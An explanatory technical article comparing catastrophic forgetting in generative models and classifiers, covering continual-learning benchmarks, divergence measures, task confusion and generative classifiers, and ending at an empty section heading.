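# Catastrophic forgetting in generative models compared with classifiers

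## What it means for a classifier or a generative model to forget

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. It is the central obstacle to continual learning, in which one model trains on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to data from earlier ones. Most research on the problem has dealt with classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, such as "cat" to a photograph. Generative models, which produce samples from a learned distribution, such as new images or text, also forget, and according to several recent papers the problem is harder in them.

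*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues expected forgetting to be mild. In 1986 they speculated that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks drastically forgot one set of data after only a little training on another. McCloskey and Cohen called this "catastrophic" because people forget much less. Networks forget because training moves the parameters toward values that suit the current data, and nothing in that process keeps them near the values that suited the old data. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

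### One sequence of tasks, two kinds of model

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, can illustrate forgetting in both kinds of model. It can be split into five tasks of two classes each: airplanes and automobiles, birds and cats, deer and dogs, frogs and horses, and ships and trucks. A model trains on each pair in turn and does not see the earlier pairs again. Training this way with no protection against forgetting is called naive fine-tuning, and it is the usual lower reference. Joint training, on all ten classes at once, is the usual upper reference. Lanzillota (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, objects that the field rarely defends its choice of joint training as the ideal, and argues that when tasks last long enough, old knowledge can stop helping a model learn and start hindering it. This objection matters more for deciding what a model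 ought to keep than for comparing how much the two kinds of model do keep.

The classifier takes a photograph x and returns ten probabilities that sum to one. Its last layer computes a score z for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities: p(class o | x) = exp(z_o) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The label is the class with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. To retain task 1, the classifier only has to keep airplanes and automobiles on the right sides of its boundaries. The probability of "airplane" for a photograph may fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without lowering accuracy.

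Naive fine-tuning does not preserve the boundaries between classes, but the measured loss depends on the test. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all ten classes without being told the task. An easier test supplies the task, so the network only has to choose between two classes, such as airplane and automobile. On this five-task version of CIFAR-10, *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) reports an average drop from each earlier task's best accuracy of 96.39 percentage points on the ten-way test and 46.24 points when the test supplied the task. Even the smaller drop leaves accuracy close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Average accuracy on the ten-way test must have started at 96.39 percent or more to fall that far, and a network that picks the right class out of ten also picks it out of two, so accuracy on the easier test must have started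 at least that high. Subtracting 46.24 points leaves between 50 and 54 percent.

In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) split the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. A network naively fine-tuned on one pair after another ended at 19.89 percent accuracy on the ten-way test, against 98.17 percent for joint training. A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about the same. When told which pair a digit came from, however, the naively trained network still reached 84.32 percent, against 99.67 percent for joint training, so it had retained much of its ability to tell the digits within a pair apart. Some of the ten-way failure is therefore not forgetting, because the network never saw digits from different pairs together and so had no chance to learn to distinguish them. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental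 Learning* (2024) calls this problem task confusion and treats it separately from forgetting.

An image generator can be trained on the same five tasks. In the simplest case it is unconditional and turns random noise into a picture. At CIFAR-10's resolution, a picture is 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. One picture reveals little about what the model has retained, because the model has to preserve the whole distribution of pictures it would produce over many draws. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe forgetting in both kinds of model as a loss of information from the model's predictive distribution, which is over classes for a classifier and over data samples for a generator. They found forgetting in both classification and generative modelling.

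The unconditional generator has retained task 1 if a tenth of its samples are still airplanes and a tenth are automobiles, and if these look realistic and vary as real ones do. Naive fine-tuning does not train it to keep producing either class. *Trajectory Replay* (Palma, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a toy example with five clusters of points arranged in a ring, where the model is trained on one cluster at a time. A faithful model would put 20 percent of its samples in each cluster, but the naively trained model put almost all of them in the last cluster to arrive.

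A class-conditional generator receives a label along with the noise, so the user decides how many pictures of each class to request, and the model cannot forget the class shares. Palma and colleagues trained one of their generators this way, on a hundred ImageNet classes, and left class shares out of its evaluation because they are "prescribed at sampling". Forgetting can still affect the pictures themselves. The label "airplane" may produce a truck, a poor airplane, or much the same airplane every time. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), a thesis on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, reports a clear case of the wrong object. As the model was fine-tuned on five concepts in turn, beginning with a particular dog, the prompt for the dog increasingly produced the latest concept instead. A class label therefore helps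 a generator much as knowing the task helps a classifier, by ruling out one kind of failure but not the others.

Mode dropping means that a generative model no longer produces some part of the data distribution, as when it stops generating airplanes. Mode collapse means that the model still covers that part but with little variety, which the thesis describes as a subtle form of forgetting. Model collapse is a different process, in which a generative model decays as it trains repeatedly on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) draws this last distinction, but it also places catastrophic forgetting "primarily" in discriminative models (classifiers and their relatives). That fairly describes where researchers have looked, but it does not fit the results of Palma and colleagues or of Sanati and colleagues on where forgetting happens.

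### Putting a number on a damaged distribution

Accuracy cannot express how far a generator's distribution has moved from the data. The usual theoretical yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. For a true distribution P and a substitute Q over a list of outcomes, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

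Suppose a generator has learned only task 1, where half the pictures are airplanes and half are automobiles. If it now produces 10 percent airplanes and 90 percent automobiles, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. The divergence rises to 1.61 nats if airplanes fall to 1 percent, and it is infinite if they disappear. With P and Q reversed, the divergence is 0.37 nats in the 10 percent case and only 0.69 nats with no airplanes. Forward KL, the direction that starts from the data, therefore gives a large penalty to a model that omits something that appears in the data.

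Palma and colleagues used a fixed classifier to label the pictures from their CIFAR-10 generators, then applied forward KL to the class shares. This class-mass error was 0.10 nats after joint training and 1.10 after naive fine-tuning of a diffusion model, a type of generator that makes an image by removing noise in steps. A generator that gave 86 percent of its output to the last two classes and divided the rest equally among the other eight would also score 1.10.

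The same divergence precisely defines what it means to update a generator without forgetting. Let q be the distribution of the earlier tasks and q′ that of the new one, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Palma and colleagues prove that the distribution ρ which minimises λD(q‖ρ) + (1 − λ)D(q′‖ρ) is the mixture λq + (1 − λ)q′, because the weighted sum equals the divergence of ρ from that mixture plus a quantity that does not depend on ρ. The choice of λ alone can make an unconditional generator produce old classes less often. For five tasks to end with a fifth of the output each, the old material must receive 1/2 of the weight at the first update, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. With a constant weight of 1/2, task 1 ends with a sixteenth of the output even if every update works perfectly.

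### How researchers try to prevent the loss

Surveys of both kinds of model sort the remedies into three families.

- Regularisation adds a penalty for changing the network, often weighted by how much each parameter mattered to earlier tasks.
- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one.
- Parameter isolation gives each task parameters of its own, which later training leaves alone.

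The boundaries between methods for reducing forgetting are loose, and the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues divides the field into six approaches. Joint training would make them unnecessary, but Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Continual Learning for Generative AI* that storage costs and privacy often rule out keeping all the old data.

### The claim that generative models have it harder

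In *CLoG*, a benchmark for the continual learning of image generators, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that generation is "more challenging" than classification because its output space "inherently possesses a significantly larger cardinality" than a set of class indices. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten possible answers, while the 3,072 colour values in an image of that size, with 256 levels each, allow about 10^7398 different pictures. They also argue that generative architectures are generally harder to optimise and to extend from task to task.

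According to the thesis on latent replay, generators "must reconstruct entire data distributions instead of merely predicting class labels". A classifier only has to maintain its decision boundaries, while a generator also has to preserve the detail on either side of them. Guo and colleagues draw the same contrast in terms of probability. A discriminative model learns P(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, while a generative model has to learn P(x), the distribution of the data itself. In their account, a discriminative model forgets mainly through drift in its decision boundary, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) allows for deeper damage, to the internal representations that support earlier tasks.

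The argument from the size of the output space is the weaker of the two. A huge output space makes generation harder to learn even when all the data is available, but it does not follow that later training erases more of what the model has learned. Text generation is also an exception. Zhang and colleagues treat it separately from their main subject and cite studies in which it tends to show less forgetting, even though a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions. Size alone therefore cannot determine how much a model forgets. They attribute the lower forgetting to the fact that a text model predicts one token at a time, each from a fixed list, which makes every step resemble classification. The argument from whole distributions is more consistent with this exception because it concerns what the model has to keep, not how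 many outputs exist. But it establishes only that a generator has more that could go wrong, and experiments are needed to find out how much does.

"Harder" is also ambiguous, and evidence for one sense of it need not support another.

The claim that generative models forget more than classifiers may mean that they lose more under the same training. Testing this requires naively fine-tuning a classifier and a generator on the same tasks and measuring how much each forgets on a common scale. The classifier's score drops by 96 points out of a possible 100 on the ten-way test, so a generator could hardly lose more.

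It may mean that **the loss is harder to prevent**. The natural measure is the share of the gap between naive fine-tuning and joint training that a remedy closes, but this depends heavily on the test. In digit experiments by van de Ven and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation, a widely used penalty on parameter change, closed about 96 percent of the gap when the test supplied the task and about 1 percent when the network had to choose among all ten digits. Replaying 100 stored images per class closed 88 percent of the gap on that ten-way test. Comparing a classifier with a generator in this sense requires using the same remedy and the same kind of test for both, because otherwise the choice of setting may produce the whole difference.

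Or it may mean that **the loss is harder to measure**. Accuracy counts a classifier's right answers, but even that can mislead because, as Sanati and colleagues point out, a learner can lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in performance. A generator has no single right answer. Its pictures can deteriorate in quality, in variety or in the shares of the classes, and a summary score can combine these into one number. The Fréchet inception distance, for example, compares real and generated images in the features of a fixed network. Trouble with measurement can then be mistaken for one of the other two kinds of difficulty. A bad score may come from blurred pictures when no class is missing, and a generator whose airplanes all look convincing may be producing the same few repeatedly.

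## Theory: the same change can spare a decision boundary and damage a distribution

A change that moves no input across the decision boundary does not reduce a classifier's accuracy. But if a generator's distribution matches the data, any shift of probability from some outcomes to others raises its divergence from the data above zero.

### A guarantee that runs one way

One model can serve as both generator and classifier. Suppose the data follow a joint distribution P over inputs and labels, such as photographs with their class names, and the model has learned an approximation Q. Sampling from Q produces labelled photographs. Q also yields a classifier, which gives each input x the label y with the highest Q(x, y). Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi call this a plug-in decision in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), because it replaces the true probabilities in the best possible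 rule with learned ones.

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike KL divergence, stays finite when a model omits a class. The plug-in classifier's excess error, meaning its error rate on the real data minus the lowest rate any classifier could achieve, is at most 2TV.

The proof is short. Write err_P(g) for the error rate of a classifier g when the data follow P, g_Q for the plug-in classifier and g* for the best classifier under P. A wrong label is an event, so the error rate of any fixed classifier differs by at most TV between P and Q. And g_Q has the lowest possible error rate under Q, by construction. Therefore

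err_P(g_Q) ≤ err_Q(g_Q) + TV ≤ err_Q(g*) + TV ≤ err_P(g*) + 2TV.

A generator of labelled pictures that retains its distribution therefore also retains a good classifier. The converse is false, because a classifier can have no excess error even when the distribution it is derived from is at nearly the maximum total variation distance from the data distribution.

### Two ways to damage a distribution

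A small example shows this with points in the plane, half from each of two classes. Each class follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, one centred at (−2, 0) and the other at (2, 0). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between the centres. It misclassifies the 2.3 percent of points that lie more than two standard deviations from their own centre toward the other class, so the best accuracy is 97.7 percent.

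Suppose a model has learned this distribution perfectly, and later training moves both centres up by 1. The line halfway between them is the same vertical line as before, and accuracy on the real data is still 97.7 percent. But the KL divergence between the data and the model's distribution is now 0.5 nats, because moving a normal distribution of variance 1 by a distance m produces a divergence of m²/2. The total variation distance is 0.38. Moving the centres by 10 would raise the divergence to 50 nats and the total variation distance almost to 1, and the classifier would still make the same decisions.

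If the centres return to their original positions and the first class's share of the model's output falls from 50 to 10 percent, the plug-in classifier's boundary moves 0.55 to the left, so it assigns fewer points to the first class. It correctly labels 92.7 percent of the first class and 99.5 percent of the second, so balanced accuracy, the average of the two, falls only from 97.7 to 96.1 percent. The total variation is again 0.38, and the class-mass error is 0.51 nats, the same as for the generator that made too few airplanes. The divergence between the full distributions of points is slightly lower, at 0.47 nats, because the classes overlap a little. The first class's share would have to fall to about 1 in 3,000 before the classifier mislabelled half of that class.

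The inequality is very loose in both cases. For labelled points, the total variation is 0.38 after the upward move and 0.40 after the change in shares, which gives upper bounds of 77 and 80 percentage points, respectively, on the rise in error rate. The actual rises are zero and 1.7 percentage points.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give names to these two kinds of damage. Old-component drift means that the model still produces the old material but its version of that material has moved away from the truth. Mass forgetting means that the old material's share of the output collapses to zero, which is the end point of the change in shares above. They prove that when old and new material do not overlap, the divergence separates exactly into the two kinds:

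D(P‖Q) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)) + α D(P_old‖Q_old) + (1 − α) D(P_new‖Q_new).

Here α is the share the old material should have, and β is the share the model gives it. The logarithmic terms measure the error in the shares, and the remaining terms measure the damage within each part. The formula applies to the example because labelled points from different classes have different labels and so never overlap. If both changes happened together, the divergence would be 0.51 + 0.50 = 1.01 nats, and balanced accuracy would still be 96.1 percent.

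### Why most inputs are safe

The fewer inputs lie close to a classifier's boundary, the more its probabilities can change without much loss of accuracy. In the example, the true probability of the second class is between 0.4 and 0.6 for only about 1.1 percent of the points. If every probability the classifier gives is within 0.1 of the true one, only those points can change label, and accuracy falls by at most 0.22 percentage points. Doubling the permitted error to 0.2 raises that limit about fourfold, to 0.93 percentage points.

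Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) prove the general rule for two classes in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*. Their margin (or low-noise) condition requires that, for every t, at most a share Ct^γ of inputs have a true probability within t of one half, excluding those at exactly one half. A larger γ means fewer ambiguous inputs. If no learned probability is off by more than ε, the excess error is at most 2Cε^(1+γ). The example has γ = 1, so the limit grows roughly with the square of ε. In the most favourable case, no input has a true probability within some fixed distance of one half, and probability errors smaller than that distance do not affect accuracy.

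The textbook by Devroye and colleagues describes an extreme case in which two classes are fully separate. The true probability of the correct label is therefore always 1, but the model gives it a probability barely above one half. The model makes no classification mistakes, though its probabilities are close to useless.

The theoretical guarantees for learning whole distributions are much weaker. Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Nonparametric density estimation*, consider a simple generator that stores its training examples and returns them at random. If the true distribution is continuous, this generator's total variation distance from it is 1, however many examples it stores, because all its outputs come from a finite set of points that has probability zero under the true distribution. For any estimation method, however sophisticated, there is some distribution from which its estimates always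 stay more than 1/4 away in total variation, even as the sample grows.

The same stored examples are enough for a classifier. The nearest-neighbour rule labels an input by a majority vote among the k closest stored examples. Stone proved in 1977 that its expected error approaches the lowest possible rate for every distribution, provided that k grows with the number of examples but more slowly. For any classifier and any fixed number of examples, some distribution still leaves it barely better than guessing. Even so, the theorem shows that a distribution is harder to learn than a decision rule. But these results concern learning from steadily growing data, and they do not describe how later training changes a model that has already learned.

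### Forgetting as a change in the model's own predictions

Judging the damage in the example required the true distribution, which is unavailable for photographs or text. Sanati and colleagues avoid this by comparing a model with itself. They copy the model many times, let each copy generate training targets from its own predictions, and train it on those targets for k steps with the usual update rule. They then average the copies' predictions and compare the average with the original model's predictions. The targets contain only information the model already had, so any change in the average counts as a loss of information.

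They call the size of this change the propensity to forget. In simplified notation, it is

Γ_k(t) = D(q_t ‖ q*_{t,k}),

where q_t is the model's predictive distribution at training step t, q*_{t,k} is the copies' average after k updates, and D is a suitable divergence. A value of zero means that the model is self-consistent.

Suppose a learner gives a coin a 0.7 probability of landing heads and, after each flip, moves its estimate by 0.1 toward the side that came up. When it trains on one flip drawn from its own prediction, its estimate moves to 0.8 with probability 0.7 and to 0.6 with probability 0.3. The average is 0.74, so by this definition the learner forgets, with a divergence of about 0.004 nats. A Bayesian learner whose prior and past flips are together worth seven heads and three tails also starts at 0.7. A simulated head moves its estimate to 8/11 and a simulated tail moves it to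 7/11, but the average is still exactly 0.7, so it does not forget.

Sanati and colleagues prove that this holds for exact Bayesian learners in general. Their propensity to forget is zero at every step and for every k, even when the learner's model of the world is wrong. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, and averaging over simulated observations multiplies by that same probability, so the two cancel. The proof requires exact updates, and neither common approximations to Bayesian inference nor networks trained by gradient descent satisfy its conditions. In Sanati and colleagues' experiments, such networks showed some propensity to forget even when the data never changed, and in a small two-task classification test this propensity rose sharply at the switch between tasks.

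The theorem applies to both classifiers and generators, so it does not show that generators must forget more. It also defines forgetting more narrowly than as a loss of performance on earlier tasks. A model that never changes has a propensity to forget of zero, however little it has learned. The measure describes how the update rule affects what the model already encodes, not how much the model has lost by training on a particular new task.

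Their account does support the point about accuracy. They write that converting behaviour into a performance score is "generally non-invertible and lossy". Forgetting and poor accuracy also need not go together. Among their CIFAR-10 classifiers, convolutional and residual networks had a much higher propensity to forget than logistic regression or a simple multilayer network, yet they reached the best accuracy.

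The experiments cannot establish whether generators forget more than classifiers. Sanati and colleagues measured classifiers with KL divergence and generators with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples through their average similarities, and the two measures have different scales. In the small experiments, the classifier also had 10 hidden units and 100 training points, while the generator had 64 hidden units and 10,000 training points. The procedure differed too, because a classifier does not model its inputs. Its copies train on real held-out inputs and generate only the labels, while a generator's copies have to generate whole samples.

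### A stricter standard is not a larger change

The two-class example shows that a change can increase the divergence without reducing accuracy. It does not show that training changes a generator more than a classifier, because the changes are assumed rather than produced by training. If the centres move right by 1 instead of up, the boundary moves with them and accuracy drops from 97.7 to 92.0 percent, while the divergence for labelled points is still 0.5 nats. The classifier's advantage therefore depends on training mostly changing the model in ways that leave the boundary in place. This condition fails in class-incremental learning, where a classifier can lose 96 of a possible 100 points on its earlier tasks.

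Theory gives a reason to expect both kinds of model to fail when trained only on new data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a generator that already has the old and new distributions exactly right and only has to learn the old material's share, β. When the two distributions do not overlap, maximum-likelihood training on new data alone gives a loss of ln(1/(1 − β)), which is smallest when β is zero. Training therefore drives the old share to zero, even though the model could reproduce the old material perfectly. A classifier trained only on examples of the new class has the same loss on each example, under its usual loss function, if it gives the old class a probability of β. Training therefore pushes it to stop predicting the old class too. Once β reaches zero, its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, and it has lost the tolerance that kept accuracy at 96.1 percent with a 10 percent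 share.

In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's model, the collapse depends on the training objective and data, not on generation as such. They show that mixing a fraction λ of old samples into the training data moves the best value of β from zero to λ. They also show that training settles on the correct share of old material when it samples from the model and minimises the reversed divergence, D(Q‖P), to a target that includes that material.

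The choice of score accounts for much of the remaining asymmetry. The drop in a classifier's probability of "airplane" from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't affect accuracy, but it raises logarithmic loss by ln(0.99/0.60), or 0.50 nats, as much as the divergence after the upward move of the two centres. A generator's score can also miss damage. After that move, 97.7 percent of the generator's points still fall on the correct side of the true boundary, so testing whether each sample is recognisable would not reveal the change.

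The stricter standard still has a practical basis. People who use a classifier usually want the right label, while people who use a generator want samples that look right and vary as the data do. A remedy that protected only the boundaries could therefore satisfy classifier users but not generator users. How much this matters in practice depends on what training does to the detail away from the boundaries, which cannot be inferred from the inequality.

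### The part of the output space that data occupy

The two normal classes can be extended to 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, with their centres differing in only one. Moving both centres together in any of the other 3,071 directions then leaves the boundary unchanged but adds to the generator's divergence. High dimension would therefore strongly favour the classifier if training moved the centres in a random direction, because nearly all of the movement would have no effect on the boundary.

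Real pictures fill very little of that space. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours to estimate how many variables are needed to describe common image collections. For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 13 to 26, depending on the number of neighbours used. For ImageNet, with 150,528 values per picture, they range from 26 to 43.

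The low dimension also helps classifiers. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish artificial pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, while controlling how many variables generated the pictures. With more variables, the classifier needed more examples to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the number of variables fixed, made little difference.

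Theoretical results for diffusion models are similar. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the rate at which a diffusion model's error falls with more data depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, not on the number of pixels. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) gives an error bound whose exponent also depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the number of pixels, although the bound still includes a factor that is polynomial in the number of pixels. The number of possible pictures therefore greatly overstates how much a generator has to learn.

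Low dimension does not necessarily make a distribution robust to change. Suppose the two classes in the plane had a vertical standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, so that the data lay close to a line. Moving both centres up by 1 would then give a KL divergence of 50 nats instead of 0.5, again with no loss of accuracy. If the data lay exactly on the line, the divergence would be infinite. The Wasserstein distance, which both diffusion papers use, measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It would be 1 in all three cases, because the centres move the same distance each time.

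*Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the original data lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace and allows the shifted data to leave it. Its error bound has one term for learning the original distribution and another for the shift, and the low dimension reduces only the learning term. The theorem does not cover training on a sequence of tasks, so whether low-dimensional data are also easier to retain remains open.

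## Theory: learning classes at different times confuses a classifier

A classifier needs examples from both classes to learn the boundary between them. If it trains first on cats and dogs and later on rabbits and ducks, it never trains on cats and rabbits together, so it is prone to task confusion even if it remembers how to distinguish the animals within each pair. A generative model avoids this problem because it can learn what cats look like from examples of cats alone. This is the main theoretical argument against the claim that catastrophic forgetting is a harder problem for generative models than for classifiers.

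For each picture, a classifier's probabilities sum to one over the labels. Training on cats raises the probability of "cat" for cat pictures but doesn't determine what the classifier will answer for a rabbit picture. A density model of cats instead spreads a total probability of one over all possible pictures. Raising the density of cat pictures therefore lowers it elsewhere, usually for rabbit pictures too, even if the model was never trained on any.

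### A classifier's loss, pair by pair

Khademi Nori and Kim put this argument into mathematical form in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*. They rewrite the loss of a classifier with N classes as a sum over its N(N − 1)/2 pairs of classes:

I(θ) = Σ_{k<l} ρ_kl(θ).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and ρ_kl is the loss on examples of classes k and l, divided by N − 1 because each class belongs to N − 1 pairs. They then arrange the pairs in a matrix and group them by task. For the four animals, the matrix has these blocks:

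| | Cat, dog (task 1) | Rabbit, duck (task 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat, dog (task 1)** | cat–dog | cat–rabbit, cat–duck, dog–rabbit, dog–duck |
| **Rabbit, duck (task 2)** | the same four pairs | rabbit–duck |

Naive fine-tuning minimises the diagonal blocks one after the other. In this framework, forgetting is a rise in a diagonal block, such as when the cat–dog loss rises as the model trains on rabbits and ducks. Task confusion comes from the off-diagonal blocks, which training never minimises. In five-task CIFAR-10, these blocks contain 40 of the 45 class pairs.

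### Two theorems and their conditions

The Infeasibility Theorem concerns a classifier that forgets as little as possible, meaning that its parameters minimise the sum of all the diagonal blocks. This classifier does not minimise the total loss if the diagonal sum and the total loss are "incompatible", which means that they reach their minima at different parameter values and each has a nonzero slope at the other's minimum. The proof is that the total loss has a nonzero slope at the minimum of the diagonal sum, so some change to the parameters would reduce it.

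The theorem therefore depends on whether the condition holds. Khademi Nori and Kim defend it by observing that new tasks always move a network's weights and damage old tasks in practice. That is evidence that two tasks pull the parameters in different directions, but the theorem requires the diagonal sum and the total loss to pull them in different directions.

Whether they do depends on how the pair losses are defined. Taken literally, the formula applies the full N-way loss to each pair. Every class then appears in the same number of within-task pairs, so the diagonal sum is a fixed fraction of the total, (C − 1)/(N − 1) with C classes per task, or one third for the four animals. The diagonal sum and the total therefore have the same minimum, and the condition fails. The description of separate cat–dog and rabbit–duck classifiers suggests instead that each task's loss compares only the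 classes within that task. The condition can hold under that definition, but the pair losses then no longer add up exactly to the N-way loss. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about classifiers that learn only within-task comparisons.

The Feasibility Theorem is the counterpart for generative models. The loss of a generative model with N classes is a sum of N terms, one for each class, with no terms for pairs of classes. If every class's term is at its minimum, so is the total. Once forgetting is prevented, generative models therefore have no further problem of comparing tasks. The theorem assumes that forgetting has been prevented, so it does not show that generative models forget less.

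"Optimal" here also refers to the generative loss, not classification accuracy. The earlier inequality for plug-in classifiers connects the two. But a model that fits each class as well as its architecture allows may still be far from the true distribution, in which case little about its accuracy follows from the theorem.

### One density model per class

A generative classifier puts the idea into practice. It learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and finds the label with Bayes' rule:

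p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_j p(x|j) p(j).

*Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) explains why this suits continual learning. Recent data distort p(y|x) because they contain only recent classes. They do not distort p(x|y), since what a cat looks like does not depend on how many cats have appeared lately. Recent data also distort the class frequencies p(y), but a running count of the labels can correct them.

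Suppose a learner sees the left of the two normal classes in the plane, centred at (−2, 0), and stores its mean, then does the same much later for the right class, centred at (2, 0). With variance 1 and equal frequencies, a class with mean μ scores x·μ − |μ|²/2 at the point x. If the point's horizontal coordinate is x₁, the score is −2x₁ − 2 for the left class and 2x₁ − 2 for the right. The scores are equal at x₁ = 0, which is the best boundary, although the learner never compared points from the two classes during training. In the words of the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues, the comparison is "deferred to test time".

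For pictures, the 2021 experiments used a separate variational autoencoder for each class. This type of generator encodes each picture as a small set of random variables, then decodes them back into a picture. No method in the comparison stored old data.

| Benchmark | Naive fine-tuning | Generative classifier | Joint training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 tasks | 19.9% | 93.8% | 98.2% | 94% |
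| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 18.7% | 56.0% | 82.1% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 8.0% | 49.6% | 54.1% | 90% |
| CORe50 (video frames of objects), 5 tasks | 18.7% | 70.8% | 71.9% | 98% |

The last two benchmarks used features from networks already trained on other images. On CIFAR-10, where the models had to learn from raw pixels, joint training stayed 26 points ahead. Separate density models removed the need to compare tasks during training, but they were not accurate enough to match a classifier trained on all the classes together.

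The CIFAR-10 models were also poor generators. When van de Ven and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier only on pictures sampled from them, it reached 13.7 percent accuracy, not much better than guessing among ten classes. The same models had scored 56.0 percent when used directly as classifiers. A density model can therefore rank classes usefully without producing good pictures. The 56.0 percent score is evidence against task confusion in generative classifiers, but only weak evidence that generators retain the abilities their users want.

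### Later versions

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, repeated the test with modern generators on ten ImageNet classes, split into two tasks of five. They tested a diffusion model and a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which builds a picture from coarse to fine as a series of tokens and assigns it a likelihood. For each kind of model, they trained a separate generator on each task. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell to 0.0 percent on the first task after training on the second. The VAR classifier scored 72.4 percent on the first task and 82.4 percent on the second, and the diffusion classifier scored 78.4 and 73.6 percent.

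The 0.0 percent makes the VAR classifier's advantage look larger than it is. Freezing the ordinary classifier's features after the first task and correcting the bias in its output layer raised its average over the two tasks from 41.2 to 72.4 percent. The VAR classifier averaged 77.4 percent, only five points more. It also needs much more computation to run, because it must evaluate a likelihood for every candidate class. In a separate test with 100 classes, Chen and colleagues report that the VAR classifier used about 4,650 billion operations per picture, even when it discarded unlikely classes early, compared with about 4 billion for ResNet-50.

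Much simpler class models work well if the features are good enough. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, describe a method that freezes a large pretrained network, maps its features into a higher-dimensional space where the classes are easier to separate, and models each class's features as a normal distribution with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a learner can update a class mean incrementally without training the network, so this step causes no forgetting.

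On CLINC, a collection of user requests in 150 classes split into ten tasks, the method reached 95.9 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for joint training and 42.1 percent for naive fine-tuning. With pretrained image features, an ensemble version matched joint training on CIFAR-10 but fell about three points short on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. *TAP* (2026) also computes class statistics on frozen features and does not replay old pictures. Its features come from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

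These methods succeed partly because they do not change the features. A mean and a covariance matrix take up little space, but they are not enough to generate a realistic picture. The methods also do not solve the problem of learning new features without damaging old ones.

### Separate models and shared generators

Using a separate model for each class or task is an extreme form of parameter isolation, so it prevents forgetting. Khademi Nori and Kim acknowledge that the generative classifiers in their comparison avoid forgetting by growing with each new class. Other classifiers can also do this and, according to the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues, a separate network per task prevents forgetting entirely when the task is given at test time. The advantage specific to density models is that their outputs remain comparable when the task is not given.

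A single generator that learns all its classes with the same parameters loses this protection. Training on a new class can change its model of the old one, so the condition of the Feasibility Theorem no longer holds. The generators that Palma and colleagues trained on successive classes needed replay or distillation (training a model to imitate an earlier copy of itself) to retain the earlier classes.

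Confusion can also return when separate class models share some components. *Reducing Class-wise Confusion for Incremental Learning with Disentangled Manifolds* (2025) gives each class its own autoencoder, but all the autoencoders share a feature extractor that continues to learn. As the features drift, confusion between the class models accumulates, and the method needs an extra loss to keep the classes apart.

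A model that reads a sentence and generates its label as text is also subject to task confusion, because it is still learning p(y|x). *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) reports that the loss in this setting comes mainly from near-duplicate classes, where the model gives a new label such as "city of death" to examples of an earlier one such as "city of residence". The theorems distinguish models of labels given inputs from models of the inputs themselves, and a language model can be used as either.

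### Bias towards recent classes

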